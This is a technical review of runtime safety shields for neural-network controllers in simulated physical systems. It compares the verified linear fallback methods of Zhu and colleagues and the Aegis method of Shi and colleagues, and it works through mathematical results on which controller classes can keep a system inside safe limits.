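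If the admissible set contains all the starting states, Aegis has verified the linear controller on the fitted model. If not, it runs the controller from the uncovered states, tries small changes to its weights in both directions, and shifts the weights in the direction that earns more reward. Aegis then recomputes the set and repeats the process until every starting state is covered. The reward function is normally the one used to train the network. Shi and colleagues chose to use reward rather than imitate the network because the network may itself be unsafe in the uncovered states. A poorly chosen reward could stop the process from ever succeeding, but it couldn't make an unsafe controller pass the check.

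Aegis has no branches, so a single linear formula must keep the system safe from every starting state. Its linear programs require the allowed states to form a convex region, such as a range for each variable, so it cannot handle an obstacle in the middle of them. Shi and colleagues attribute the same restriction to the earlier method. But that method's three certificate conditions don't require a convex safe region, only that the average of two valid certificates is also valid. Zhu and colleagues also built a wrapper for a simulated car that had to avoid an added obstacle.

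In the Aegis pendulum example, the pendulum starts within 20° of upright, moving at up to 20° per second, and must stay within 30° and 30° per second. LQR gave the controller −1.902*η* + 1.000*ω*, where η is the angle and ω is the angular velocity. Its admissible set did not include the corner where the pendulum starts at 20° and 20° per second. After several refinements, the controller was −1.913*η* + 0.989*ω*, and Shi and colleagues report that its set covered all the starting states. The published coefficients do not reproduce that result with the linear model published beside them, perhaps because of a misprint, so these numbers are best read as an illustration of the steps.

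### A threshold instead of a prediction

The last step is to choose the threshold. If it is too low, the wrapper keeps overruling harmless actions, and if it is too high, it lets dangerous ones through. Aegis simulates the network and wrapper together and counts the violations *V*, the interventions *I*, and the necessary interventions *N*, meaning those that prevented a violation. It then looks for the threshold that minimizes

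log(*V* + 1) − *N*/(*I* + 1)

Evaluating a threshold takes many simulated runs, so Aegis uses Bayesian optimization to keep the number of evaluations low. It fits a statistical curve to the scores found so far, estimates the curve's uncertainty at each point, and next tries the threshold with the largest expected improvement. For the pendulum, the resulting threshold is about 0.22, which means the network keeps control as long as its action is within that distance of the linear controller's.

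Under this formula, the optimizer can choose a threshold that allows a violation. With natural logarithms, a single violation adds 0.69 to the score, while the second term can subtract almost 1. A threshold that allows one violation but makes nine necessary interventions out of every ten scores about −0.21. The optimizer would choose it over a threshold that allows no violations but makes only one necessary intervention out of ten, which scores about −0.10. It would not choose a threshold with two violations over one with none, because two violations add 1.10, more than the second term can offset.

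A more basic problem is that an action can be close to the linear controller's and still be unsafe. Suppose the cart's position and velocity are both 0.5. The linear controller chooses −1.5, which takes the cart to position 1 and velocity −1, exactly at its limits. If the network proposes −1.6, a wrapper with a threshold of 0.2 would allow it, since the two actions differ by only 0.1, and the velocity would drop to −1.1, outside the limit. A lower threshold wouldn't solve this, because any push even slightly stronger than the linear controller's breaks the limit in that state. A safety proof based on a threshold therefore requires the linear controller to stay safe under every deviation the threshold allows.

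The threshold can also block safe actions. When the cart is at rest at position 0, the linear controller does nothing. If the network proposed 0.8, the cart would stay at position 0 with a velocity of 0.8, and that state is still inside the hexagon. The threshold rule rejects this action. With the hexagon as its safe set, the wrapper of Zhu and colleagues would allow it and block the −1.6, because the wrapper checks the state an action leads to rather than how much the action differs from the linear controller's.

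### How far each proof reaches

Zhu and colleagues' proof covers the network and the wrapper together, for any network and any length of time. However, it applies to a model of the system, and they assume that the designer knows the equations of motion. They replaced the non-polynomial expressions in the pendulum's equations with polynomial approximations. They also computed each new state by multiplying the current rate of change by the length of the time step and adding the result to the current state. They acknowledge that this method can be inaccurate for strongly nonlinear systems and that more precise formulas exist.

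The method can allow for disturbances such as an unexpected bend in the road. The designer adds an unknown term with fixed bounds to the equations, and the third certificate condition must hold for every value within those bounds. Zhu and colleagues propose estimating the bounds by fitting a normal distribution, but that distribution is unbounded, so any cut-off leaves some chance of a larger disturbance. Their published run-time rule checks only one predicted state. It also needs a margin, because a disturbance can push the system out of the safe set even if the predicted state is just inside it.

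The Aegis proof covers less, showing only that the linear controller, acting alone, keeps the fitted model within its limits from every starting state. It doesn't cover runs in which the network takes some of the steps, and the evidence for those comes from simulation. The combined system broke no limits in tests by Shi and colleagues. But when they replaced the tuned threshold with random ones and left the synthesis of the linear controller unchanged, an average of 117 runs in 1000 broke a limit.

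The fitted model adds another gap between the proof and the original system. Shi and colleagues compared the model's predictions with the original simulations over 5000 steps and found an average error of about 3 parts in 100 million. This is good evidence that the linear model was accurate in the runs they tried. A proof about the original system would need a bound on the largest error, especially near the limits, where the fallback controller has to work and a linear approximation is probably least accurate.

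A proof about the combined system is still possible when the dynamics are learned. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) also uses an LQR controller as the fallback, but it learns the dynamics with a Gaussian process, which gives an uncertainty estimate with every prediction. Before each step, the wrapper checks what would happen if the network acted once and the fallback then took over. The network may act only if, with high enough probability, the fallback would return the system to a known safe set within a fixed number of steps without breaking a limit on the way.

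The proof adds up the risks that the wrapper accepts at each step. For example, to keep the total risk to at most 1% over 1000 steps, the wrapper can accept a risk of at most 0.001% per step. Like the guarantee for the wrapper of Zhu and colleagues, this one holds for any network, but it only limits the probability of failure. It also depends on the Gaussian process producing realistic estimates of its own errors.

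Goodall and Belardinelli's theorem takes the linear controller and its safe set as given, so their method still needs prior knowledge. The controller must keep the system inside that set under every allowed disturbance, and computing such a set normally requires a model of the system. The learned model lets the network leave the set and return, but it doesn't provide the set.

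## What happened when linear shields were tested on neural policies?

Two studies have tested linear shields on neural policies. Zhu and colleagues used fifteen simulated systems, and Shi and colleagues later compared Aegis with the earlier method on eight. Without a shield, the networks failed in up to 37% of runs, but no run broke a safety limit with either shield. The studies differ sharply on how much the shields reduced performance. In the first, the shielded network settled the system faster than its linear fallback controller in every test, and often much faster. In the second, the shield took away most of the network's advantage.

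### Fifteen simulated systems

Zhu and colleagues ran each system 1,000 times for 5,000 steps, or 50 seconds of simulated time. The systems have 2 to 18 state variables and include a DC motor, a satellite, a diabetic patient's blood sugar, and a line of eight cars that must keep a safe distance apart. The researchers measured performance by counting the steps until the system settled into a steady state, so a lower number is better.

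On seven of the systems, the network never failed and the wrapper never intervened. Those tests provide no evidence that the wrapper protects the system, but they compare the network alone with a linear controller on the same task. The DC motor settled in 11.9 steps under the network and 12.2 under the linear controller. A cooling system for three server racks settled in 14.6 and 40.1 steps, respectively.

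On the other eight systems, the bare network sometimes failed:

| System | State variables | Linear formulas in fallback | Failed runs, bare network | Interventions | Steps to settle, wrapped network | Steps to settle, fallback alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 2 | 182 | 185 | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum (23° limit) | 2 | 3 | 60 | 65 | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
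| Self-driving car | 4 | 1 | 61 | 236 | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Lane keeping | 4 | 1 | 36 | 64 | 375.3 | 643.5 |
| Four-car line | 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| Eight-car line | 16 | 1 | 40 | 1,080 | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 1 | 371 | 93,703 | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

The wrapper prevented all of these failures, as the proof implied it would. The simulations presumably used the same equations as the proof, so this result tests the software more than the model.

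Across all fifteen systems, the fallback controller alone took a median of 36% longer to settle than the wrapped network. On the server cooling, cart-pole and self-driving car systems, it took 2.7 to 3.5 times as long. These linear controllers were clearly worse at the task but still good enough to keep the network safe.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the network and wrapper together can retain the network's performance. But they don't report the bare network's settling times on the eight systems where the wrapper intervened, which they would need to show this. On seven of the eight, the wrapper intervened less than twice per run on average, so it had little opportunity to slow the network down. A small loss is likely on those seven systems, but the study did not measure it.

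A single linear formula was enough on eleven of the fifteen systems, including the two with the most variables. The quadcopter, pendulum, cart-pole and four-car line used two to four formulas. Aegis, which can only use one, later succeeded on versions of all four. The comparison isn't exact, because Aegis verified its controllers on fitted linear models and its pendulum had a looser limit of 30°. Still, it suggests that some of the extra formulas were unnecessary.

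Other researchers have allowed several formulas from the start. In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020), Anderson, Verma and colleagues divided the state space with flat boundaries and gave each region its own linear controller. They wanted a class of controllers expressive enough for good learning but still easy to verify.

### Repeated corrections

After an intervention, the same network acts again in almost the same state, so it may repeat its mistake. This happened on the eight-car line, where the network alone failed in 40 runs but the wrapper intervened 1,080 times. Zhu and colleagues found that the network often proposed another unsafe action on the next step. The cars needed several corrections before they reached a state the network could handle. The researchers report that every intervention on this system occurred in a state that was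 actually unsafe.

The oscillator needed far more interventions. Most of its 18 variables belong to a filter that smooths its signal, and the filter's output has to stay below a threshold. When the network ran without the wrapper, the system often moved back and forth across the safety boundary. The wrapper intervened about 94 times per run, or on 1.9% of all steps. Zhu and colleagues report that 74% of these interventions prevented an unsafe decision, while roughly 24,000 did not. They attribute this to how they fitted the fallback controller, because the network made so many unsafe decisions that the penalty for unsafe states outweighed the reward for imitating the network.

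During a long series of corrections, the linear controller is effectively controlling the system, so its poor performance matters more than it would in an occasional single step. The low share of interventions over a whole test can hide this effect.

The wrapper also checks every proposed action, so it takes computing time even when it doesn't intervene. It added 2% to 10% to the running time on fourteen systems and 21% on the oscillator.

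### A larger safe set takes more computing

A barrier certificate of higher degree can follow the true boundary of the safe states more closely, so it restricts the network less, but it has more terms to evaluate at every step. Zhu and colleagues tested this trade-off by building wrappers with certificates of degree two, four and eight for three systems.

| System | Degree | Coefficients | Interventions | Added running time |
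|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 4 | 15 | 40,542 | 7.8% |
| Pendulum | 8 | 45 | 30,787 | 8.8% |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 70 | 128,851 | 7.0% |
| Self-driving car | 8 | 495 | 123,671 | 26.9% |
| Eight-car line | 2 | 153 | 43,952 | 8.4% |
| Eight-car line | 4 | 4,845 | 37,990 | 9.2% |

The higher degree was worthwhile for the pendulum, where it reduced interventions by 24% and added one percentage point to the running time. For the car, it reduced interventions by only 4% and nearly quadrupled the added running time. The number of coefficients explains much of the difference, since it grows quickly with the number of variables. A degree-eight certificate for the eight-car line would have 735,471 coefficients, and the solver did not find one within two hours. It also found no degree-two certificate for the pendulum or the car in that time.

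Shi and colleagues tried to reduce the computation the earlier method needed by using certificates of degree one, but the search never succeeded. It could not have succeeded on these systems, because a safe region with limits on both sides needs a certificate that curves. An upright pendulum, for example, is halfway between two unsafe states, one leaning too far left and the other too far right. A function of degree one that is positive at both is also positive halfway between them, so it would class the upright pendulum as unsafe.

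The intervention counts in this experiment are 35 to 620 times those for the same three systems in the main test, and Zhu and colleagues don't explain why. The comparison between degrees can still be sound if they kept everything else the same, but the absolute numbers are a poor guide to how often such a wrapper intervenes.

### Changed conditions

A wrapper could also spare engineers from retraining a network when conditions change. To test this, Zhu and colleagues trained larger networks, with hidden layers of 1,200 and 900 neurons. Training each one took at least 1,500 seconds. They then altered the systems and built new wrappers without changing the networks. Each wrapper took 239 to 581 seconds to build and needed only one linear formula.

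With a cart-pole whose pole was 15 centimetres longer, the old network failed in 3 of 1,000 runs, and the new wrapper prevented these failures with 8 interventions. With a heavier pendulum, the network failed 77 times, and the wrapper needed 8,748 interventions to prevent those failures. With a longer pendulum, it failed 76 times, and the wrapper needed 7,060. When an obstacle was added to the self-driving car's path, the network alone failed in 203 runs. The wrapper kept the car safe but intervened 108,320 times, on about 2% of all steps.

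One linear formula was enough to keep each altered system safe, which supports the safety part of the hypothesis. The performance part remains open because Zhu and colleagues give no settling times for these tests. The designer also has to notice the change and describe it in the model before building the new wrapper.

A network that has never learned about an obstacle will keep steering towards it, and the wrapper must correct it each time. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, measured the effect of these repeated corrections. They started with networks that already had barrier certificates and added obstacles. Their method repairs the certificate near each obstacle and retrains the network there if necessary. They compared it with dynamic model predictive shielding, a newer kind of wrapper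 whose fallback is not limited to a linear formula.

On the harder of two benchmarks, with three added obstacles, the wrapper intervened 1,354 times in 200 runs. The wrapped network succeeded in 97% of runs and earned an average reward of 51.30, while the repaired network succeeded in all of them and earned 54.59. The wrapper took 573 seconds of computing time and the repair method took 96, including the one-time repairs. With a single obstacle, the wrapper's reward was within 2% of the repaired network's on both benchmarks. A wrapper therefore reduces performance little when the network rarely needs correcting, but a lasting change in the surroundings is a reason to change the network as well.

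### Aegis against the earlier method

Shi and colleagues' eight systems are variations on five machines, and each system has two to seven inputs. The two pendulums differ in length, the two self-driving cars in how far they may stray from the centre line, and the two cart-poles only in network size. Each test again consisted of 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps, and the researchers repeated it ten times.

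| System | Failed runs, bare network | Interventions, earlier method | Interventions, Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 182 | 296 | 232 |
| Pendulum, 1.0 m | 41 | 50 | 45 |
| Pendulum, 1.5 m | 166 | 211 | 120 |
| Cart-pole, smaller network | 47 | 1,941 | 1,133 |
| Cart-pole, larger network | 96 | 826 | 690 |
| Self-driving car, 2.0 m | 35 | 147 | 127 |
| Self-driving car, 1.5 m | 60 | 292 | 139 |
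| Four-car line | 7 | 18 | 17 |
| Average | 79 | 473 | 313 |

Both wrappers reduced the failures to zero. Since the Aegis proof doesn't cover the network and wrapper together, the simulations are the main evidence that the combination is safe. At 95% confidence, no failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 3 in 1,000. Running 10,000 simulations without a failure would lower that limit to about 3 in 10,000, but only for starting states and conditions like those in the tests.

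On average, Aegis intervened about a third less often than the earlier method. One cart-pole accounts for nearly two thirds of the total reduction, and on the four-car line the difference was a single intervention. Aegis had a clearer advantage in time and memory. It added 1.28 seconds of running time on average, compared with 2.76 for the earlier method, used 0.85 megabytes of memory instead of 3.34, and took 112 seconds to build instead of 337.

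The second study is probably not fully independent of the first. Its failure counts for the quadcopter, the shorter pendulum and the first cart-pole exactly match those that Zhu and colleagues reported for similar tests, so Shi and colleagues probably reused some of the networks or results. However, the intervention counts for the earlier method don't match. On a pendulum with a 30° limit, Zhu and colleagues counted 414 interventions, while Shi and colleagues counted 50. A reduction from 473 to 313 is small compared with this difference.

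Shi and colleagues also tested Aegis with parts of the method removed. When they used the plain LQR controller without refining it, 43 of 1,000 runs broke a limit, about half as many as with the bare networks. Even an unverified linear controller therefore gave some protection.

With random switching thresholds, an average of 117 runs in 1,000 failed, compared with 79 for the networks without a wrapper. A badly tuned wrapper therefore made these systems less safe than no wrapper, even though its fallback controller was safe when it acted alone. Switching between two controllers can take a system to states that neither would reach alone. The badly tuned wrapper also intervened 642 times, twice as often as the tuned version.

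### How much of the network's advantage survived

Shi and colleagues also compared the network alone, the linear controller alone, and the two together, which the first study did not do. On average across their eight systems, the network took 13.3 steps to settle, the linear controller took 25.1, and the combination took 23.6. The combination was therefore 1.5 steps faster than the linear controller, about an eighth of the network's 11.8-step advantage.

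This is the strongest evidence in either study that a linear shield can substantially reduce performance, but it is hard to reconcile with how rarely Aegis intervened. Aegis averaged 313 interventions in five million steps, or about one in every 16,000 steps. On six of the eight systems, it intervened fewer than 250 times in 1,000 runs, so at least three quarters of those runs had no interventions. In those runs, the network should have settled the system exactly as fast as it would have alone.

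The figures don't strictly contradict each other. If the settling times come from the same kind of runs, the intervention counts mean that at most 30% of runs had any intervention. Those runs would have to take about 35 steps longer on average to raise the overall average from 13.3 to 23.6. This could happen if they were mostly difficult runs in which the bare network would have failed. Some of the apparent slowdown may also come from comparing different runs, if the researchers left failed runs out of the bare network's average but included the rescued versions in the wrapped network's.

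The Aegis switching rule could in principle cause a large slowdown, because it keeps every action within a fixed distance of the linear controller's. But a network that often proposed actions beyond that distance would trigger many interventions, and the intervention counts are low.

Shi and colleagues don't reconcile the two results. They attribute the slowdown to the "no free lunch" theorem, which they take to mean that gaining safety means losing stability. But that theorem is about the average performance of optimization algorithms over all possible problems, and it doesn't predict how much a particular wrapper slows a particular network.

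Shi and colleagues' settling times also differ greatly from those in the first study, where the wrapped network needed 681 steps on the cart-pole. That value alone would bring an average over eight systems to at least 85 steps. Shi and colleagues must therefore have used a different definition of a steady state, different starting conditions or substantially different systems. The loss of seven eighths is a warning rather than a reliable estimate until someone repeats the measurement and reports settling times and interventions for the same runs.

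Settling time is also a narrow measure of performance. A controller can settle a car quickly by steering violently, while a slower one can use less energy and give a smoother ride. Neither study measured energy use, comfort or how closely the system followed a changing target, so a wrapper could worsen performance on those measures more or less than it worsens settling time.

### Later tests on other tasks

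Neither study ran the same wrapper on the same task with both a linear fallback and a more capable one, which would be the most direct way to measure what is lost by restricting the fallback to linear controllers. Some later experiments compare different controllers on the same task, but none changes only the fallback.

In *Learning When to Act* (2026), Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues trained networks to choose both an action and how long to hold it. Longer intervals save communication and computing, but an unstable system can fall over during a long wait. A fallback LQR controller took over at the shortest interval whenever a one-step prediction exceeded a limit. The main tests used a simulated pendulum, a cart-pole and a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane.

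At the shortest interval, the linear controller alone was always stable but saved no communication. When the researchers fixed its interval at the network's average, it lost control of all three systems after an average of 1.1 to 2.4 seconds. A classical rule for choosing the interval kept the linear controller stable, but the network's intervals were 1.45 to 3.51 times as long.

These results fit the hypothesis well. The linear controller could not do the network's task of staying stable while acting rarely, but it was good enough as a fallback, where it could act as often as necessary. It was also rarely needed. In the best cart-pole result, the wrapper intervened on 0.04% of decisions, and with the SAC training method it never intervened.

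Here the wrapper helped performance too. Without it, the intervals were 1.27 to 1.84 times shorter. The networks in this experiment had trained with the wrapper in place, unlike those in the two earlier studies.

All three systems only had to stay near a balance point, where a linear model is most accurate. Haroon and colleagues also tried a quadrotor with 12 state variables, but its fallback failed their safety condition at the shortest interval they used. The network flew it without intervention, so that test provides no evidence that a linear fallback could have kept it safe.

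Goodall and Belardinelli, who also used an LQR fallback, report no safety violations on a set of simulated control tasks and higher rewards than several other safe learning methods. Those methods differ from theirs in many ways besides the fallback, so the comparison doesn't show how much using a linear controller reduces performance.

*PA-SaR* (2026) describes a test on simulated search-and-rescue robots in which the fallback was better than the network at finishing the job. The fallback used model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead with a model before each action. Over 250 test runs, the wrapper replaced about 37% of the network's proposed actions, and the robots succeeded in 30% of runs. The researchers then added a rule that handed control to the fallback permanently after 40 steps with no new ground observed. Success rose to 40%, with the fallback giving about 65% of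 the commands. The fallback on its own completed more runs than the wrapped network, though the unwrapped network explored faster.

Zhu and colleagues' argument for a simple fallback depends on the network being better at the task and rarely needing correction. Neither condition held for the rescue robots. When a wrapper replaces more than a third of the actions, the fallback's ability to do the task strongly affects the result, and a controller chosen only for safety could keep the robots safe but leave them stuck.

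## Which classes of controller can keep a system safe?

In eleven of the fifteen tests by Zhu and colleagues, one linear formula was enough to keep the system safe. Designers cannot use tests like these to determine in advance which systems a controller class can handle, but for some kinds of system they can prove it mathematically. Suppose a wrapper has to keep a system inside a given set of states. A controller class is enough if it contains a controller that, in every one of those states, picks an action that keeps the system inside the set. That controller does not have to do the task well.

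### A cart between two walls

A cart runs on a straight track between walls at positions −1 and 1. Its state is its position *p* and velocity *v*, which is positive when the cart moves right. The action *u* is its acceleration, which must lie between −1 and 1 and can change at any moment. Hobbs and colleagues used the same vehicle but limited its speed.

The stopping-distance rule for a car and a wall now applies on both sides. A cart moving right can avoid the right-hand wall exactly when *v*² ≤ 2(1 − *p*), and a cart moving left can avoid the left-hand wall exactly when *v*² ≤ 2(1 + *p*). The states that meet these conditions form the maximal safe set. On a graph of velocity against position, the set has two straight sides, where the cart is at a wall and moving away from it, and two curved sides, where the cart is moving toward a wall with just enough room to stop.

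On the set's two curved edges, the only safe action is full braking, which is *u* = −1 for a cart moving right and *u* = +1 for a cart moving left. Inside the set, any action is safe for at least a moment, and a cart at rest against a wall only has to avoid pushing into it.

No formula of the form *ap* + *bv* + *c* can keep the system in this set. The states (−1, 2), (−0.125, 1.5) and (0.5, 1) all lie on the first curved edge, so the formula must equal −1 at each of them. Because these points do not lie on a straight line, the formula must then equal −1 everywhere, which is the wrong action on the other edge.

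Adding higher powers of *p* and *v* doesn't help, however many terms the polynomial has. On the first edge, *p* = 1 − *v*²/2, so any polynomial in *p* and *v* becomes a polynomial in *v* alone. It must equal −1 for every *v* between 0 and 2. A polynomial that is constant over an interval is constant everywhere, so it also equals −1 at *v* = −√2, where *p* = 0. But a cart at position 0 moving left at speed √2 is on the other edge and needs *u* = +1.

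For this cart, the form of the controller class matters more than its size, since a rule with no coefficients keeps the cart safe. The rule brakes against the motion, setting *u* to −1 if the cart is moving right, +1 if it is moving left, and 0 if it is at rest. From any state in the maximal safe set, the cart stops before it reaches the wall and stays at rest.

The impossibility argument assumes that the formula's output has to stay between −1 and 1. If the motor cuts larger commands off at those limits, the formula only has to be −1 or less on the first edge and +1 or more on the second. The linear formula −*p* − *v* then works. On the first edge it equals −1 + *v*²/2 − *v*, which is at most −1 because *v* is between 0 and 2 there, and the second edge follows by symmetry. More generally, −*αp* − *βv* with the same cut-off holds the whole set exactly when *α* ≥ 1 and *β* ≥ (1 + *α*)/2.

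Hobbs and colleagues also used the formula −*p* − *v* as their controller. With their speed limit of 1, it again keeps the system safe from every state in the maximal safe set. Their ellipse covers only about three quarters of that set, so the missing quarter is due entirely to the proof. The formula can hold the whole set because the cut-off turns it into a rule with three pieces: full push left, the linear formula, and full push right.

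*Constrained Model Reference Control for Helicopter Upper Modes* (Schließus, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arrangement in autopilot functions designed for a model of the Airbus H145. To hold a vertical speed, the autopilot controls the jerk, which is the rate at which the acceleration changes, so speed and acceleration correspond to the cart's position and velocity. In the paper's example, the limits are 5.08 m/s for speed, 1.2 m/s² for acceleration and 6 m/s³ for jerk. Reducing the acceleration from its limit to zero takes 0.2 seconds, during which the speed changes by another 0.12 m/s. At full acceleration, the autopilot therefore has to start reducing the acceleration by the time the speed reaches 4.96 m/s. A conventional planner that freezes the planned speed at its limit plans a motion the helicopter cannot follow.

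Schließus and colleagues first calculate the maximal safe set, then find linear control formulas that keep the system inside it when the input is cut off. They chose linear control partly because it is easier to certify and fits on a small flight computer. An exact formula for the set exists only for systems with up to three state variables, and larger systems need numerical methods.

Extreme actions like the cart's full braking are common at the edge of a maximal safe set. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) uses a method that calculates how far from the unsafe set the best possible controller could keep the system under the worst disturbance. The standard safety controller picks the action that increases this distance fastest. If the effect of a single action is proportional to its strength, the fastest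 increase comes from one end of its range, so at the edge the controller only has to choose between full force one way and full force the other.

Two-valued rules switch abruptly, which makes real machines jitter. Borquez and colleagues reduce the jitter by computing all the safe actions in a given state, so that the wrapper can choose a milder one if it exists.

### Checking only the corners

The argument for the cart was specific to it, but a general test exists for a large family of systems. *Admissible sets and feedback control for discrete-time linear dynamical systems* (Gutman and Cwikel, 1986) studies systems whose next state is *As* + *Bu*, where *s* is the state, *u* is the action, and *A* and *B* are fixed tables of numbers. The allowed states and the allowed actions each form a *polytope*, which is a bounded region with flat sides, such as a polygon in two dimensions. Limits that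 give each variable its own range have this form.

The vertex control theorem in *Polyhedral Control Design* (Houska, Müller and Villanueva, 2024) states that a polytope of allowed states is a controlled invariant set exactly when each corner has an allowed action that takes the system to a state inside the polytope. A designer therefore only has to check the corners. Any other state in the polytope is a weighted average of the corners, so the controller can apply the same weighted average of the corner actions. Because the system is linear, the next state is the same weighted average of the states that the corners lead to. Those states are all inside the polytope, so their average is too.

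The designer can also build a controller from the corner actions by cutting the polytope into triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions, that meet at a central point where the action is zero. In each triangle, exactly one linear formula matches the actions at the corners. *On the Construction of Safe Controllable Regions for Affine Systems* (2016) uses this method to build a controller that is linear in each piece and has no jumps between pieces. A piecewise linear controller can therefore always keep a linear system inside a controlled invariant polytope.

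For some shapes, one linear-plus-constant formula is always enough. *Configuration-Constrained Tube MPC* (2022) gives the example of a simplex, which is a triangle in two dimensions and a tetrahedron in three. A simplex has as many corners as the formula has coefficients, so one formula can match any choice of actions at the corners. If a shape has more corners than that, one formula generally can't match every choice.

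Blanchini, Miani and Savorgnan point out in *Dynamic augmentation and complexity reduction of set-based constrained control* (2008) that ellipsoids also need only one linear formula. But the largest ellipsoid that a controller can keep the system inside may be much smaller than the maximal safe set. Polytopes can come as close to the maximal set as the designer likes, but a closer fit takes more corners. Blanchini and colleagues credit this trade-off to Blanchini's earlier survey, *Set invariance in control* (1999). Legat, Raković and Jungers propose intermediate shapes made of pieces of ellipsoids in *Piecewise semi-ellipsoidal control invariant sets*.

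Blanchini and colleagues illustrate the corner method with another cart, which has no walls to hit and can accelerate at up to 8 in either direction. They want to keep its state in a hexagon with corners at (3, 0), (0, 4), (−4, 4) and the three opposite points. The corner actions are −8, −8 and −4, with the signs reversed at the opposite corners. The hexagon splits into six triangles, and opposite triangles share a formula.

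| Corners of the triangle, besides the centre | Formula that matches the corner actions |
|---|---|
| (3, 0) and (0, 4) | −2.67*p* − 2*v* |
| (0, 4) and (−4, 4) | −*p* − 2*v* |
| (−4, 4) and (−3, 0) | −2.67*p* − 3.67*v* |

(The paper prints a different formula for the last triangle, but it doesn't give the paper's own action at (−3, 0).)

The middle formula, −*p* − 2*v*, keeps the cart inside the hexagon from any starting point in it, so this cart doesn't need the other two. The formula gives −3 at (3, 0), −8 at (0, 4) and −4 at (−4, 4), all within the motor's range, and at each corner the cart moves into the hexagon. The theorem guarantees a piecewise controller, but a simpler one may also exist.

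For a fixed polytope, a linear program can determine whether one formula is enough. The corner conditions are linear inequalities in the formula's unknown coefficients, so solving the linear program either finds coefficients that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist. This is a more reliable way to tell whether a linear system needs several formulas than counting the branches in a program from Zhu and colleagues, because their method also adds a branch when a proof or a search fails.

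The test only covers the chosen polytope, and the formula might keep the system inside a different one that also contains the starting states. Searching for the polytope and the actions together is much harder, because the unknowns multiply each other and the problem is no longer convex. To avoid this, Houska and colleagues describe fixing the directions of the polytope's faces and letting the computer only move them in or out.

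The number of corners can also become a problem. A box in *n* dimensions has 2*n* faces but 2ⁿ corners, so a box for an 18-variable system, the largest size that Zhu and colleagues tested, has 262,144 corners. The number of pieces can grow even faster. Blanchini and colleagues mention a four-variable system whose safe polytope has 60 corners and splits into 296 pieces. Opposite pieces share a formula, so there are 148 different formulas.

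### Where a linear formula cannot work

A linear controller with no constant term takes zero action when the state is zero, and its action doubles when every state variable doubles. In *Scope and Generalizations of the Theory of Linearly Constrained Linear Regulator*, D'Alessandro and De Santis (1999) found systems that such a controller cannot keep safe because of these properties. In one of them, a single action *u* drives two variables, *x* and *y*. The next value of *x* is 0.5*x* + 5*u*, the next value of *y* is 0.8*y* + 4*u*, and both must stay between 1 and 2.

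When *x* and *y* are both 1, *u* has to be at least 0.1, or *x* falls below 1. When both are 2, *u* can be at most 0.1, or *y* rises above 2. A linear formula fails because its action doubles when both variables double, so it would be at least 0.2 in the second state. Yet an even simpler controller, the constant action *u* = 0.1, keeps both variables within their limits forever. Adding a constant to the linear formula solves the problem here, but D'Alessandro and De Santis say that a constant isn't enough in general. The formulas that Zhu and colleagues and Shi and colleagues found for the pendulum have no constant, which matters less there because upright is the zero state and the limits are symmetric around it.

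Linear controllers can also fail because the system is uncertain. *Geometric control of algebraic systems* (2021) traces this finding to work by Petersen in 1985. In *Robust state feedback control of LTV systems*, Blanchini and Megretski (1999) give examples of linear systems whose coefficients change quickly and unpredictably. A nonlinear controller that reads only the current state can stabilise these systems, but no linear controller with fixed coefficients can, even with memory. Stabilising a system is a stricter requirement than keeping it within limits, so these examples don't show whether a linear controller could keep such systems safe.

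If the system is known exactly, memory does make linear controllers more capable. Blanchini and colleagues proved that a single linear formula with enough memory variables can keep the state inside any controlled invariant polytope that is symmetric about zero. Their method treats the polytope as the projection of a simpler shape in a higher dimension. The hexagon, for example, is the projection of an eight-faced solid with corners at (3, 0, 0), (0, 4, 0), (−4, 4, 1) and the opposite points. A linear formula in three variables has three coefficients, which is enough to match the actions at those three corners.

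The third variable, *z*, is a number that the controller stores and updates. Calculating the controller from the corner actions gives *u* = −2.67*p* − 2*v* − 6.67*z*, while *z* changes at the rate −0.67*p* − 3.67*z*. For the four-variable system, 26 memory variables replace the 148 formulas. However, the guarantee holds only if the memory starts at a value that fits the current state. In a wrapper, the policy changes the state between interventions, so the fallback controller would have to choose a suitable value each time it took over.

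### Avoiding an obstacle and reaching a goal

Some tasks are impossible for any controller whose action changes continuously with the state. Suppose a robot in a ring-shaped corridor must reach a doorway from wherever it starts. It must move clockwise when it is just to one side of the doorway and anticlockwise when it is just to the other, so its velocity must reverse somewhere along the rest of the ring. If the velocity changes continuously, it is zero at some point there, and a robot that starts at that point never moves.

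That robot is stuck but safe, whereas a vehicle that cannot stop would crash. Suppose a car always moves forward at speed 1 and can move sideways at up to speed 1. A barrier two units ahead extends one unit to either side of centre. The car starts anywhere from two units left of centre to two units right, and it can get around the barrier from all of these positions. From the far left it can pass only on the left, and from the far right only on the right. Under a controller without jumps, the point where the car reaches the barrier line changes continuously with the starting position. As the start moves from far left to far right, that point moves from one side of the barrier to the other, so the car hits the barrier from some start in between.

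The rule "steer left if left of centre, otherwise steer right" gets the car past the obstacle from every start, but it has a jump at the centre. Linear formulas and standard neural networks of any size have no jumps, so they can't get the car past from every start unless it can always pass on the same side. That exception may explain why one linear formula was enough when Zhu and colleagues put an obstacle in the path of their simulated car.

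*Reach Control on Simplices by Piecewise Affine Feedback* (2012) studies a linear system with a constant drift that starts inside a simplex and has to leave through one chosen face without crossing any other. A controller without jumps may fail because it creates a point where the system comes to rest. But the paper proves that if some schedule of actions works from each starting state, then a single controller made of linear-plus-constant pieces, possibly with jumps between them, works from all of them.

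### How much error a safe controller can tolerate

A simple controller can keep a system safe by approximating an error-tolerant safe controller closely enough. Suppose a controller *K* keeps the system inside a set *S* even with an error of up to *λ* in its action at every step. Then any policy whose action always differs from *K*'s by at most *λ* also keeps the system inside *S*, because the difference is equivalent to an error within that bound.

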